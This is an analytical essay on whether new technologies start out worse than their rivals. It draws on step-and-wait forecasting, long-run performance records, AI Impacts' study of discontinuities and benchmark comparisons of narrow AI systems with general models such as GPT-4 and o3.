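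Sood and Tellis found no case in which the market lead changed hands repeatedly between firms or technologies. Performance and market position can behave differently, as they did for monitor makers. Sony kept investing in cathode-ray tubes after 1996 and released a flat-screen version, and for a few years the resolution figures seemed to justify that choice. But Samsung, which had backed liquid crystal, became the largest maker of liquid-crystal monitors, and Sony later had to seek a joint venture with it.

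### Steps, waits and changes of lead

Two technologies that improve at constant rates can cross only once, but most technologies in these records went years without improving and then jumped. Sood and colleagues estimated the typical size of these jumps and the typical wait between them for 25 technologies. The figures below give their logarithmic jumps as percentages.

| Technology | Typical step | Typical wait |
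|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamp | 12% | 19.7 years |
| Arc-discharge lamp | 11% | 10.1 years |
| Gas-discharge lamp | 31% | 14.0 years |
| LED lamp | 40% | 3.6 years |
| Cathode-ray tube | 46% | 3.6 years |
| Liquid-crystal display | 65% | 3.3 years |
| Magnetic memory | 42% | 1.3 years |
| Optical memory | 260% | 10.8 years |

The two discharge lamps could have traded the lead on these figures alone. If a gas-discharge lamp enters at 100 when the best arc-discharge lamp stands at 92, an 11 per cent step five years later takes the arc lamp to about 102 and into the lead. In year 14 a 31 per cent step takes the gas lamp to 131, and it leads again. The long-run average rates stayed at about 1.9 per cent a year for gas discharge and about 1 per cent for arc discharge, so smooth curves would have shown the gas lamp ahead throughout.

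Steps also limit how long the lead can keep changing. If a technology improves in regular steps, its performance always lies between its long-run trend line and one step below that line. The order of two technologies is in doubt only while their trend lines are close enough for these bands to overlap. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two step sizes in logarithms, and g₁ and g₂ the long-run growth rates. The lead can then alternate for at most

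(s₁ + s₂) / |g₁ − g₂| years.

For the two discharge lamps, this limit is 0.37 / 0.0094, or about 40 years. It is about 19 years for the two kinds of screen and 10 years for magnetic and optical memory. The screens exchanged the lead over five years, well within the limit. The formula is only a rough guide because real steps are irregular, but it shows that repeated crossings need large steps or similar long-run rates, and that they stop once the faster technology leads by more than about one step.

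The memory figures suggest how an old technology could briefly lose the lead to one that improves much more slowly. A single step in optical memory multiplies density by 3.6, a gain that takes magnetic memory four to five years. Sood and Tellis do not name the two memory technologies that crossed repeatedly, so the pair may not be magnetic and optical memory.

### The sailing ship effect

Another possible cause is that makers who see a rival coming may work harder to improve what they already sell, and so delay or reverse the crossing. S. C. Gilfillan described such improvement in his 1935 history of the ship, and W. H. Ward later named it the sailing ship effect. In his blog post *The Sailing Ship Effect*, Rickard repeats the usual claim that sailing ships improved more in the 50 years after the steamship appeared than in the 300 years before. He gives no data, and the claim depends heavily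 on how one counts improvements.

Some researchers doubt the effect, even for sailing ships. Sandro Mendonça examined the shipping record in 2013 and concluded that owners had modernised merchant sailing ships before steamships became effective competitors. If he is right, fear of steam can't have caused the improvement. Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, re-examined two cases that other writers had treated as prime examples and found the effect in neither. Two cases can't show that the effect never happens, but they show that repeated claims in the literature are poor evidence for it.

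Howells tested a strict version, in which firms deliberately speed up innovation in their existing technology because a radical substitute threatens it. An old technology can improve after a rival appears for other reasons:

- Its makers borrow parts or methods from the newcomer. Sailing ships, for instance, took over iron hulls from steamships.
- The newcomer takes the uses that suited the old technology least, so the average performance of what remains goes up.
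- The improvement was already under way.

Carburettors became markedly more efficient in the 1980s, after electronic fuel injection arrived. Daniel Snow traced part of the gain to electronic components that carburettor makers took from fuel injection, and part to carmakers switching the models least suited to carburettors to fuel injection. Someone who saw only the rise in efficiency would have credited it to a last burst of effort by carburettor makers.

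Gas lighting is a better candidate for a deliberate response to a new technology. The Welsbach mantle, a fabric mesh that glows brightly in a gas flame, made gas light several times more efficient. The gas industry was slow to adopt it and did so once electric bulbs had begun to compete. Because the mantle was available before the industry wanted it, competition explains its adoption better than its invention.

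In chip lithography, an old technology survived for decades without a clear last effort. Rebecca Henderson found in 1995 that optical lithography had repeatedly passed the limits engineers predicted for it, because lenses improved and chipmakers learned to get more out of the equipment than forecasters had assumed. In a 2016 study of successive generations of lithography equipment, Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor found that the speed of replacement depended on whether the parts and materials around the new generation were ready and how much the parts around the old one could still improve. Replacement was slowest when the new generation still lacked those parts and materials while better components kept extending the life of the old equipment.

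Evidence from many markets also goes against the effect as a general rule. Sood and colleagues tested whether rivalry speeds improvement or spreads money and researchers too thinly. As the number of competing technologies in a market rose, improvements became smaller and less frequent. Rivalry evidently did not make technologies improve faster on average, but the estimate pools old technologies with new ones, so threatened old technologies could still be an exception.

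The effect isn't needed to explain the improvement in lamps either. Sood and Tellis write that arc-discharge lamps improved every few years from their entry onwards, which describes steady progress rather than a sudden reaction to gas discharge. The later estimate of one step every ten years is much slower, but it doesn't suggest a burst of effort either. In monitors, Sony did respond to liquid crystal with new cathode-ray tubes, but nobody has shown that the tubes would have improved more slowly without the threat.

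### The step-and-wait model

If performance moves in steps, a forecaster should predict when the next step will come and how large it will be. Sood and colleagues built a model called Step And Wait to do this. It holds a technology's performance flat for a predicted wait, raises it by a predicted step, and repeats this as far ahead as the forecaster wants.

Both predictions combine a technology's own history with the history of the others. Leaving aside other influences, the expected size of the next step is

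w × (the technology's own average step) + (1 − w) × (the average step across technologies), with w = n / (n + c).

Here n is the number of steps the technology has already taken, and c is a constant that the model estimates from all the data. Suppose c is 2, a technology's own steps average 0.3 in logarithms, and steps elsewhere average 0.6. After one step, the weight w on the technology's own average is one third and the forecast is 0.5. After eight steps, w is 0.8 and the forecast is 0.36. For a technology with no history, the forecast is the average of the others. The model uses the same rule to predict the wait between steps.

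The model then adjusts each prediction for features of the technology and its market, including its year and order of entry, the number of rivals, the number of steps it has taken and the usual wait between them. Later technologies tended to take larger steps after shorter waits.

Sood and colleagues tested the model on 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. They held back the most recent five years for each technology, fitted the models to the rest, and compared the forecasts with what happened. They had eight rivals:

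- Exponential growth, the form of Moore's law, under which the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals.
- Three S-curves, the logistic, Bass and Gompertz models.
- Two models of irregular change: one by Sunil Gupta that was designed to predict when shoppers will next buy and how much, and one called Tobit II.
- A regression on yearly changes.
- A rule that performance will not change at all.

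To make the comparison fair, Sood and colleagues also fitted the smooth curves to all the technologies together, added the same features to some versions, and made each curve pass through the last known point. The table gives the median error over the five unseen years. The absolute errors appear to be in logarithms, so 0.13 would mean an error of about 14 per cent.

| Model | Absolute error, no features | Absolute error, with features | Percentage error, no features | Percentage error, with features |
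|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 | 5% | 7% |
| No change | 0.24 | n/a | 6% | n/a |
| Gupta | 0.26 | 0.31 | 7% | 8% |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 | 8% | 7% |
| Bass | 0.28 | 0.56 | 8% | 21% |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 | 9% | 7% |
| Tobit II | 0.41 | 0.34 | 14% | 16% |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 | 12% | 7% |
| Regression | n/a | 0.55 | n/a | 13% |

Step And Wait had the lowest absolute error in both versions. But predicting no change came second among the models without features, and it had a lower percentage error than the full Step And Wait model. Many technologies barely change over five years, so this prediction is often right.

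The comparison by technology also makes the model look better than it is. Step And Wait had the lowest error, or tied for the lowest, on ten of the 25 technologies. Its error was zero on five of those ten, almost certainly because the technology did not change and the model had predicted no step. The no-change rule would have done equally well on those five, but Sood and colleagues left it out of this comparison.

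Forecasts matter most when a technology is about to move up the ranking, and the lamp forecasts were poor at that point. Step And Wait's average error for LEDs was 1.39, a factor of about four, and every rival model was off by a factor of at least three. Three of the rivals had the same error of 1.47, which suggests that they predicted no change and that the other forecasts were also far too low. None of the models predicted the gains that would take LEDs past discharge lamps.

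Sood and colleagues suggest that the model could have helped Sony invest in liquid crystal in time. Their test doesn't show this, because the years held out for testing were 2005 to 2009 and the contest was over by 2001. They also say managers could have foreseen the rise of lithium-ion batteries before 2006. By then Tesla had chosen them, while General Motors was spending more than a billion dollars on hydrogen fuel cells. But Sood and colleagues treat lithium-ion, lead-acid and nickel-cadmium batteries as one technology, the galvanic cell, and estimate its long-run growth at 6 per cent a year, against 19 per cent for fuel cells. A manager who trusted those rates would have favoured the fuel cell, as General Motors did.

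The estimates are more useful for correcting loose claims about exponential growth. The version of Moore's law with an 18-month doubling time implies a logarithmic growth rate of 0.46 a year. Only wireless data transfer grew faster, at 0.60, though optical fibre came close at 0.44. Magnetic storage took 28 months to double.

### Rank at entry and rank later

LEDs now produce more light per watt than any other lamp, including the arc-discharge lamp, which started above its rivals while LEDs started far below. Early LEDs gave roughly a thousandth as much light per watt as the best discharge lamps of the 1960s. At the growth rates that Sood and colleagues estimate for LEDs and gas discharge, LEDs would have needed more than 90 years to catch up. They took about half that, so even a forecast based on those rates would have put the crossing decades too late.

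Printers followed a similar pattern with a shorter delay. Inkjet had the lowest performance of any printer technology at its introduction but went on to dominate the market. Sood and colleagues credit "small but frequent steps", but their own estimates show that the steps were frequent but not small. The typical inkjet step multiplied resolution by about 2.5, more than for any other printer technology. Laser printers improved by similar amounts, but the time between steps was more than twice as long.

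How a new technology compares with its rivals at entry is therefore weak evidence of how it will compare later, even when it starts out ahead. Newer technologies have tended to improve faster than older ones, with a correlation of more than 0.6 between growth rate and year of introduction. A technology that starts ahead is thus likely to face later entrants that improve faster. Part of the correlation may only reflect age, however, since percentage gains tend to shrink as a technology matures.

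A technology that loses the lead doesn't usually disappear. Dot matrix printers stayed on sale beside laser and inkjet machines, partly because they strike the paper and so can print through carbon copies. Low-pressure sodium lamps long produced more light per watt than any other lamp, but their deep yellow light hides other colours, so they lit roads while less efficient lamps lit homes. The lighting chapter in *Innovation in Global Industries* groups incandescent, gas-discharge and arc lamps as the traditional technologies and contrasts them with LEDs. All three were still in use about a century after the first of them went on sale.

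Buyers can keep an old technology in use alongside a new one. Weingarden, in *How Market Incumbents Can Navigate Disruptive Technology Change*, describes a model by Deepa Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James in which people may give up the old technology more slowly than they take up the new one. Earlier models of successive generations assumed the two rates were equal, which ruled out lasting coexistence. The new model distinguishes "leapfroggers", who account for the growth of the new technology; switchers and opportunists, who take sales from the old one; and dual users, who keep both in use. In the early years of a new technology, leapfroggers are the largest group in developing countries, while dual users are the largest in developed ones. The same two technologies can therefore coexist for years in one country while the newer one takes over quickly in another.

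## Long-run performance records and breaks in trend

Sood and Tellis compared individual technologies with their rivals. Other researchers choose a task, such as storing energy, and record the best performance available in each period from any technology. Such a record can span more than a century and several technologies, and researchers don't have to decide which older technology a new one competes with.

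Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, then at MIT, compiled records of this kind for six functions. Their 2006 article covered information, and *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) extended the work to energy. The functions include transforming information, which means calculating, and transforming energy, which means changing its form, as engines and electric motors do. Most of the measures divide what a device delivers by something scarce that it uses up, such as space, weight or money.

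| Function | Main measure | Period | Yearly gain | Yearly gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing information | Data per unit of volume | 1880–2004 | 20.8% | 26.2% (from 1920) |
| Moving information | Bandwidth | 1850–2004 | 18.9% | 19.1% |
| Transforming information | Calculations per second | 1890–2004 | 36.8% | 30.9% |
| Storing energy | Watt-hours per kilogram | 1884–2005 | 2.8% | 3.1% (from 1950) |
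| Moving energy | Watts × kilometres | 1889–2005 | 13.2% | 4.3% |
| Transforming energy | Watts per kilogram | 1881–2002 | 5.3% | 6.4% (from 1896) |

Across the two articles, Koh and Magee studied 14 measures, and an exponential curve, meaning a constant percentage gain each year, fit all of them reasonably well. Only engine power per dollar seemed to level off. They suspect that engine makers were spending money on fuel economy, noise and emissions instead. The performance of individual technologies, such as alternating-current power lines, did level off, but a newer technology then raised the record.

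### When a newcomer takes over the record

If P_i(t) is the performance of technology i in year t, the record is

B(t) = max P_i(t), taken over every technology that does the job.

A new technology has no effect on the best performance on sale (B) while it trails the leader. If it catches up gradually, B starts to climb faster when the new technology overtakes the leader, but does not jump. If it goes on sale already well ahead of the leader, B jumps that day.

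Koh and Magee found almost no jumps in the long-run performance records. Lithium batteries overtook lead-acid ones in energy storage, and high-voltage direct current overtook alternating current in power transmission, without a visible break in either record. The new technologies must therefore have taken the lead at roughly the level the old ones had reached.

Long-run performance records don't show where new technologies started. A technology that goes on sale far behind its rival and catches up leaves the same record as one that improves just as fast but stays in the laboratory until it matches the rival.

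A technology's long-run rate of improvement sometimes changes. Amaya and Magee (2008), in *The Progress in Wireless Data Transport*, found that the top speed of wireless links rose by about 5 per cent a year from 1895 to 1979 and by about 51 per cent a year afterwards. They attribute the change to cellular networks, which divide a region into small areas so that operators can reuse the same frequencies. The top speed did not jump when cellular networks arrived.

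Electric power transmission may be an exception. Koh and Magee estimate that in 1890 the power electricity could carry, multiplied by distance, was perhaps a hundred times what ropes, belts and shafts could manage. Projecting back at the rates they report, 13.2 per cent a year for electrical transmission and 0.7 per cent for mechanical, the two would have been equal around 1851, some thirty years before the first public power stations opened. Either electricity started out ahead, or it improved much faster in its first decade than it did later. Koh and Magee had too little data on the earliest power lines to tell which, but they say there may have been a modest jump.

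They attribute the general smoothness to accumulating knowledge. If each year's improvement is proportional to what engineers already know, performance grows by a constant percentage, and a new technology that draws on the same knowledge continues the trend. A newcomer that draws on different knowledge could change the rate. This is plausible, but it explains the path of the leading technology, not how far behind a newcomer might be when it first goes on sale.

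### How large a jump a smooth chart can hide

The information records span such a wide range that even a big jump would be hard to see. Storage per unit of volume rose about 15-billion-fold between 1880 and 2004. The exponential curve accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of performance, but if the data points are spread evenly over the period, the remaining 8 per cent means that a typical point lies about a factor of seven above or below the curve. A new technology could have entered at several times the best existing density without standing out from the trend.

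Battery performance per kilogram rose only about 28-fold in 121 years, and the fitted curve accounts for 94 per cent of the variation. By the same calculation, a typical point lies within about 28 per cent of the curve, so a new battery with three times the previous record performance would have stood out clearly. The smooth trend is therefore much better evidence for batteries than for data storage that new technologies had only small leads when they took over.

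The difference in scale also helps to explain why these records look smooth while Sood and colleagues found step-like paths. Their typical step for magnetic memory was 42 per cent, which takes up about 1.5 per cent of the height of a logarithmic chart covering a 15-billion-fold rise. The record is also smoother than any single technology's path because one technology may improve while another does not.

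How smooth a record looks also depends on which technologies the researcher includes. Koh and Magee's series for information stored per dollar begins in 1920 and covers mechanical and electronic storage. Printing on paper was cheaper until about 1990. If paper had stayed at the same price, machines that improved by 26 per cent a year would still have stored only about a tenth as much per dollar as paper around 1980. If the series had included paper, paper would have held the record for seventy years, and the record would not have shown the machines' improvement during that time.

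### Technologies that never reach the top

Researchers who fit these curves leave out technologies that trail the leader. Koh and Magee used only the highest values in each period. Amaya and Magee did the same for wireless, and state that they excluded systems "introduced later" that performed more poorly because they wanted to describe the leading capability. That suits their purpose, but it removes the cases needed to count how often new technologies start out worse.

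Koh and Magee's energy article does discuss several of the trailing technologies.

| Newcomer | Compared with | Measure | How it stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flywheels | Batteries | Energy per kilogram | Behind from 1970 to 2005 |
| Capacitors | Batteries | Energy per kilogram | Behind throughout, by a factor of about 100 in 2005 |
| Lithium batteries | Lead-acid batteries | Energy per kilogram | Ahead from about 1980 |
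| Lithium batteries | Lead-acid batteries | Energy per dollar | Behind until at least 2005 |
| Gas turbines | Piston engines | Power per kilogram | Ahead after development in the 1930s and 1940s |
| Gas turbines | Steam engines | Efficiency | Behind until the 1980s |

The table can't show how often new technologies start out worse, since it contains only cases that Koh and Magee happened to discuss. Lithium batteries and gas turbines each appear twice because how they compare with older technologies depends on the measure. Not all the dates refer to products on sale. Sony sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991, so the lithium figures from around 1980 must describe laboratory cells or a different kind of lithium battery.

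Flywheels were improving by about 11 per cent a year and capacitors by about 15 per cent, while batteries were improving by 2.8 per cent. In 2005 the best flywheel held 117 watt-hours per kilogram and the best battery held 190. At those rates flywheels would have caught up with batteries in about six years and capacitors in about 42. The projection for flywheels was wrong, since those in ordinary use still hold much less than good lithium batteries. A record of only the best available technology would not have shown that flywheels and capacitors were gaining on batteries.

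### Breaks measured in years of progress

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, looked for the opposite of a smooth record. Its researchers wanted to know how often technology has improved abruptly, as evidence about whether AI might. They measure a break by how many years early the new level arrived. If performance had been growing at a constant logarithmic rate g and reached P when the trend implied only P_e, the break is worth

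ln(P / P_e) / g years.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* examined 38 trends for breaks worth at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It found 88 breaks in 20 of the trends. Of these, 39 were worth at least 100 years of progress, and they occurred in 15 trends.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported on 37 of the trends and found that ten events caused large, robust breaks and five caused moderate, robust ones. Another 48 events departed less clearly from the researchers' best guess at the trend.

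The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, caused one of the largest breaks. Messages had until then crossed the ocean by ship, and AI Impacts estimates that the cable brought 2,085 years of progress in the speed of sending a short one. A second cable in 1866 added another 1,335 years. The telegraph started out faster than ships, though at a high price per word.

Aeroplanes are harder to classify. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, averaged 106 knots, which AI Impacts (2015) counts as 351 years of progress in how fast a military payload could cross the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had been flying since 1903, but they had no score on this measure until one could cross the ocean, so the record jumped as soon as one did. The flight was made in a converted bomber and wasn't part of a service that anyone could buy, so the break doesn't show that aeroplanes entered the transatlantic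 market ahead of ships.

Breaks often came without any new technology. The same list has six breaks of more than ten years in transatlantic payload speed, and only two introduced a new way of making the trip. These were the 1919 flight and the R-7 missile of 1957, which could cross at about 10,000 knots. The other four came from familiar sailing ships on Columbus's second voyage, the steamship *Oregon* in 1884, and faster propeller aircraft in 1938 and 1945.

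Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress also makes it look bigger where that progress was slow. At Koh and Magee's rates, a tenfold gain equals about 83 years of progress in battery energy per kilogram but only about seven in calculations per second. To reach the ten-year threshold, a battery would have to be 32 per cent better than the trend and a computer 23 times better. A new computing technology could therefore go on sale far ahead of its rivals without AI Impacts counting a break.

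A better technology can also leave a trend undisturbed. AI Impacts found that penicillin caused no break of more than ten years in US deaths from syphilis. Deaths depend on how many people catch the disease and get treated, not just on the drug, so the lack of such a break is poor evidence about how penicillin compared with older drugs.

The proportion of trends with breaks, 20 of 38, is probably higher than it would be for technology in general. The group's brief to researchers, quoted in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, was to start from a list of technologies "which others purport were discontinuous". Even in this sample, almost half of the trends had no break worth ten years of progress.

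### Cement, glass and minicomputers

Several decades earlier, in a 1986 paper, Tushman and Anderson had looked for sudden advances within each of three industries, airlines, cement and minicomputers. They distinguished advances that build on what existing firms already know from "competence-destroying" ones, which make that knowledge obsolete. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, they expected competence-destroying advances to bring in more new firms and drive out more old ones, and the data supported this. The airlines had no competence-destroying advance, so this prediction could be tested only in cement and minicomputers.

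Anderson and Tushman followed up in 1990 with a study of cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. In the cycle they describe, a discontinuity starts an "era of ferment" in which rival designs compete, and then one design usually becomes the industry standard unless patents prevent it. Sales peak after the standard emerges. Most of the technical progress they observed came during the eras of ferment.

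They call the standard a "dominant design". This differs from a dominant technology, which is the best performer when a newcomer arrives. In the industries they studied, the standard always lagged behind the technical frontier, and the version of the technology that caused the discontinuity never became the standard. The first version of a breakthrough could therefore outperform everything before it and still lose to a later design that was not the best available.

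These studies are a poor source for how new technologies start out, because Tushman and Anderson count an innovation as a discontinuity only if it greatly improves on the best price or performance in the industry. Suppose 100 new technologies go on sale and 90 start out worse than the ones they challenge. Of the ten that start out better, four are far better. A researcher who lists discontinuities will find only those four and conclude that every new technology started out better. The list would be the same if only ten of the 100 had started out worse, as long as four were still far better.

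Disruption research has the reverse problem. It starts with leading firms that fell, so it collects many newcomers that looked inferior. Combining the two lists would not cancel the biases, because the share of weak starts would depend on how many cases each group of researchers had collected.

A technology that causes a discontinuity may have started out worse than its rivals. It might sell for ten years as an inferior product and then improve so much in the eleventh that it far surpasses everything else. A researcher who tracks only the industry's best performance would date the discontinuity to the eleventh year and miss the ten before it. Some discontinuities also don't involve a new platform. Advances that build on existing firms' skills may be better parts or larger equipment, which Sood and Tellis would classify as component or design innovations.

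### What a share would require

A researcher could find out how many technologies start out worse by comparing each newcomer's performance in its first year on sale with the best performance recorded that year. The long-run data include the yearly best but usually not the newcomer's first-year performance, because Koh and Magee's figures for trailing technologies begin when journals or agencies such as NASA started to report them. A technology that failed quickly may have left no figures at all.

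Later work by Magee's group covers more technologies but does not measure how often new ones start out worse. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (2014; journal version 2016), Magee, Basnet and colleagues found that an exponential over time fitted all 28 of their "technological domains" well. MIT News describes a domain as a set of products that do one job using one branch of scientific knowledge. That is close to a platform technology, so these series show how fast each technology improved without showing what happened when one replaced another. The rates could help to predict when a newcomer will catch up, given its starting point.

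The records also cover few fields. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) report that researchers have reliable measurements for just over 30 domains, which account for less than 15 per cent of US patents. Hardly anyone has measured software or clinical medicine in this way. The measured fields may differ from the rest, since people are more likely to keep long records where buyers care about a single number that keeps improving.

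In his 2008 workshop slides, *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation*, Magee counted more than 40 long-term cases of exponential improvement, with rates from about 1 to 45 per cent a year. He listed the level of performance at which new technological approaches emerge as one of his questions for further research.

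## Narrow AI services compared with general agents

Long performance records cover hardly any software, so they can't show how narrow AI services first compared with general agents. The debate began with arguments about what developers and buyers would want. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that developers build advanced AI as a large collection of services, each limited to one kind of task, such as translating text, recognising speech or planning a car's route. Some services would design and test new ones, and others would coordinate the existing ones, so that together they could do whatever one general agent could.

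Drexler's main example of a narrow AI service is translation. A translation system turns one text into another and then stops, but doing this well may require knowledge of history, psychology or engineering. Drexler's "narrow" therefore describes the task, and a narrow service could be as large and as expensive to run as a general agent.

Drexler expects high-level services to arrive before self-improving general agents. He argues that anyone who could build such an agent could more easily use the same techniques to build services. He also argues that optimising a system for a bounded task leaves it fewer resources for anything else. If he is right, general agents will have to beat narrow services that already perform well. His argument does not require the services to start out worse.

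The writer Gwern Branwen takes a nearly opposite view in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He calls a system a tool if it only supplies information, as a route planner does, and an agent if it also acts. Tools are slower because people have to act on their output. For example, if a trader's approval takes half the time of each trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of trading. Gwern also argues that an agent can do anything a tool can by taking no action, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

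Gwern writes that agents are harder to build and may need far more computing power to train, but that they end up performing better. Agents could therefore follow the popular pattern in which a newcomer starts out weak and later overtakes its rivals.

Both tools and agents can be narrow or general. For example, a trading program that places its own orders is a narrow agent, and a chatbot that answers any question but does nothing else is a general tool. Gwern's argument counts against narrow services mainly where people have to carry results from one service to the next, because a general agent would save them that work.

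### Which of the two is the newcomer

Narrow software came first in many markets. A chess computer beat the world champion in 1997, Google opened its translation service in 2006, and firms were selling speech recognition before either. ChatGPT, which brought general language models to a mass audience, appeared in November 2022. If the later arrival counts as the new technology, as it does with lamps and disk drives, then the general system was the new technology in these markets and challenged the narrow software.

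Newer narrow AI services often enter a market after general models. For example, a firm that trains a small model in 2026 to sort customers' emails competes with general models that can already do the job. In some markets, a general model has therefore challenged older narrow software and then been challenged by a newer narrow model.

Suppose a narrow program scores 90 on a task and a general model scores 80. The newcomer started out worse if the general model came second, but better if the narrow program did, so getting the order wrong reverses the conclusion.

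### Narrow systems that were ahead

Finance offers some of the clearest early comparisons. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on eight sets of financial problems. For each set, they also gave the score of the best model trained specially for the task. They worked at Queen's University in Canada and at J.P. Morgan, so they had no obvious reason to favour OpenAI.

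The scores below are out of 100. The last two rows show the percentage of correct answers, and the others show F1, a measure that falls when a system gives wrong labels or misses right ones. GPT-4's score is its best across the prompting methods Li and colleagues tried.

| Task | Narrow system | Narrow score | GPT-4 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting commodity headlines | BERT | 95.4 | 86.0 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | CRF | 82.7 | 56.7 |
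| Identifying how two named things are related | LUKE | 56.3 | 46.9 |
| Judging the tone of financial news | FinBERT | 84 | 86 |
| Judging the tone of news and microblogs | RoBERTa-large | 87.1 | 88.1 |
| Judging the tone of tweets about shares | RoBERTa-Twitter | 72.0 | 72.1 |
| Answering questions about company accounts | FinQANet | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| Answering a series of linked questions | FinQANet | 61.2 | 76.5 |

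The narrow systems did much better than GPT-4 on three tasks and about as well on three others. GPT-4 did much better on both sets of questions about accounts, which require arithmetic as well as reading.

Most of the narrow designs were older than GPT-4. FinBERT dates from 2019, and the conditional random field (CRF), a statistical method for labelling words, dates from 2001. GPT-4 was the newcomer on tasks that such models already did, and it started out worse than they were on at least some of them. Assuming that the narrow service is always the challenger would make the same scores look like strong starts by narrow systems.

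The CRF's lead depended heavily on its training data. It scored 82.7 after training on agreements similar to those in the test, but only 17.2 after training on general news, below GPT-4's score without any examples. The test had only 98 samples, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a 26-point gap is too large to dismiss.

Narrow systems were also much cheaper. In 2023, OpenAI charged 3 cents per thousand tokens (word fragments) of input to GPT-4. Li and colleagues sorted each headline by asking six yes-or-no questions. If each question and its examples took 200 tokens, GPT-4 would have cost about 3.6 cents a headline, or $36 for a thousand. A BERT model, which did better on this task, is small enough to run on an ordinary computer for almost nothing.

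New narrow AI systems have also started out ahead of existing general models. OpenAI built o1-ioi from its general model o1 to compete in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that o1-ioi had a rating of 2,214 on CodeForces, a website that hosts programming contests, compared with 1,673 for o1. If CodeForces ratings work like chess ratings, o1-ioi should finish ahead of o1 about 96 per cent of the time.

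A smaller example is xLAM-2-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Salesforce built to call software tools. It beat the general models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at that task, according to a paper by NVIDIA researchers that argues for small models. This is weaker evidence than the financial comparisons because it concerns a company's own product, which the company trained specifically for tool calling.

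### Narrow systems that began behind

Bloomberg, the financial data company, announced its own language model two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. *BloombergGPT* (Wu et al., 2023) reports that the model performed best among the compared models with tens of billions of parameters, and sometimes matched or beat models several times larger.

The results change when BloombergGPT is compared with GPT-4. Li and colleagues compared the two on five tasks, along with three older general models. They took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper, so the test conditions may not match exactly.

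| Task | BloombergGPT | Best of three older general models | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of financial news | 51 | 50 | 86 |
| Tone of news and microblogs | 75.1 | 53.1 | 88.1 |
| Sorting headlines | 82.2 | 79.4 | 86.0 |
| Finding names | 60.8 | 61.0 | 56.7 |
| Linked questions about accounts | 43.4 | 36.3 | 76.5 |

BloombergGPT beat all three older models on four of the five tasks and was about level with the best of them on the other. It did worse than GPT-4 on four tasks and better only at finding names. Since an older general model, GPT-NeoX, was just as good at finding names, financial training probably doesn't explain that lead.

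BloombergGPT started out worse than the best available technology on most of these tasks, though it did well against models of its own size. Bloomberg's comparison with similar-sized models is fair for judging whether financial training helps a model of a given size, but a bank choosing between BloombergGPT and GPT-4 would need to compare those two directly.

BloombergGPT's poor results and BERT's success suggest that a model can be narrow in two ways, by subject or by task. BloombergGPT specialised in finance, learning from many kinds of financial text, and could attempt many tasks, while BERT learned one task from labelled examples. On headlines, the much smaller BERT scored 13 points higher than BloombergGPT. Training on one task evidently improved performance more than training on one subject, at least for work this simple and repetitive.

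### Narrow systems that general ones overtook

FinQANet, the narrow system for questions about company accounts, kept its lead over general models for only a few months after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT's best score on single questions was 63.9 per cent, five points behind FinQANet. GPT-4 scored 78.0 per cent, nine points ahead, with a prompt that made it write out its reasoning before answering. Without that prompt it scored 68.8 per cent, against 68.9 for FinQANet.

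The same change happened in programming contests over several models. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode systems generated up to a million candidate programs for each problem, then chose ten using a strategy designed by engineers. AlphaCode 2, from December 2023, did better than about 85 per cent of CodeForces competitors. OpenAI's general model GPT-4o, released in May 2024, did better than only 11 per cent, but o1 reached 89 per cent later that year. The two companies tested their systems on different contests, so o1's small lead over AlphaCode 2 is doubtful, but the gap between AlphaCode 2 and GPT-4o is far too large to be explained that way.

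OpenAI's own figures allow a closer comparison, because it tested all these systems in the same way.

| System | Type | CodeForces rating | Share of competitors beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | 808 | 11% |
| o1 | General | 1,673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | Narrow | 1,807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, with a filter on answers | Narrow | 2,092 | 96% |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | Narrow | 2,214 | 98% |
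| o3, early version | General | 2,724 | 99.8% |

Extra training on programming accounts for 134 of the 541 points that o1-ioi gained over o1. The other three-quarters came from generating many programs and choosing among them. The engineers wrote software that grouped programs by whether they gave the same outputs on test inputs, scored each group, and submitted the most promising programs.

The general model o3 soon outperformed the specialised o1-ioi. It rated 1,051 points above o1, about twice o1-ioi's gain. OpenAI did not give o3 a strategy designed for programming contests. During training, o3 had learned to write simple, slow programs and check its faster ones against them, which replaced part of the hand-built system.

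The Olympiad results agree with the ratings. In the live 2024 contest, o1-ioi scored 213 of 600 points with the 50 submissions allowed per problem. It would have averaged 156 if it had submitted programs at random. On the same problems, o3 scored about 396, above the gold-medal mark of roughly 360. OpenAI generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem with o1-ioi, but only about 1,000 for each whole problem with o3. However, o3 didn't necessarily use less computing, because each of its attempts may have taken more.

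With 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi would have scored 362. It could write programs good enough for a gold medal but could not reliably pick them out. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models and reported the o3 results after the contest, though it checked that o3 had not seen the problems in training. The comparison is reasonable evidence for programming contests, where a computer can check an answer exactly, but weaker evidence for work such as customer service, where nobody can test 10,000 replies automatically.

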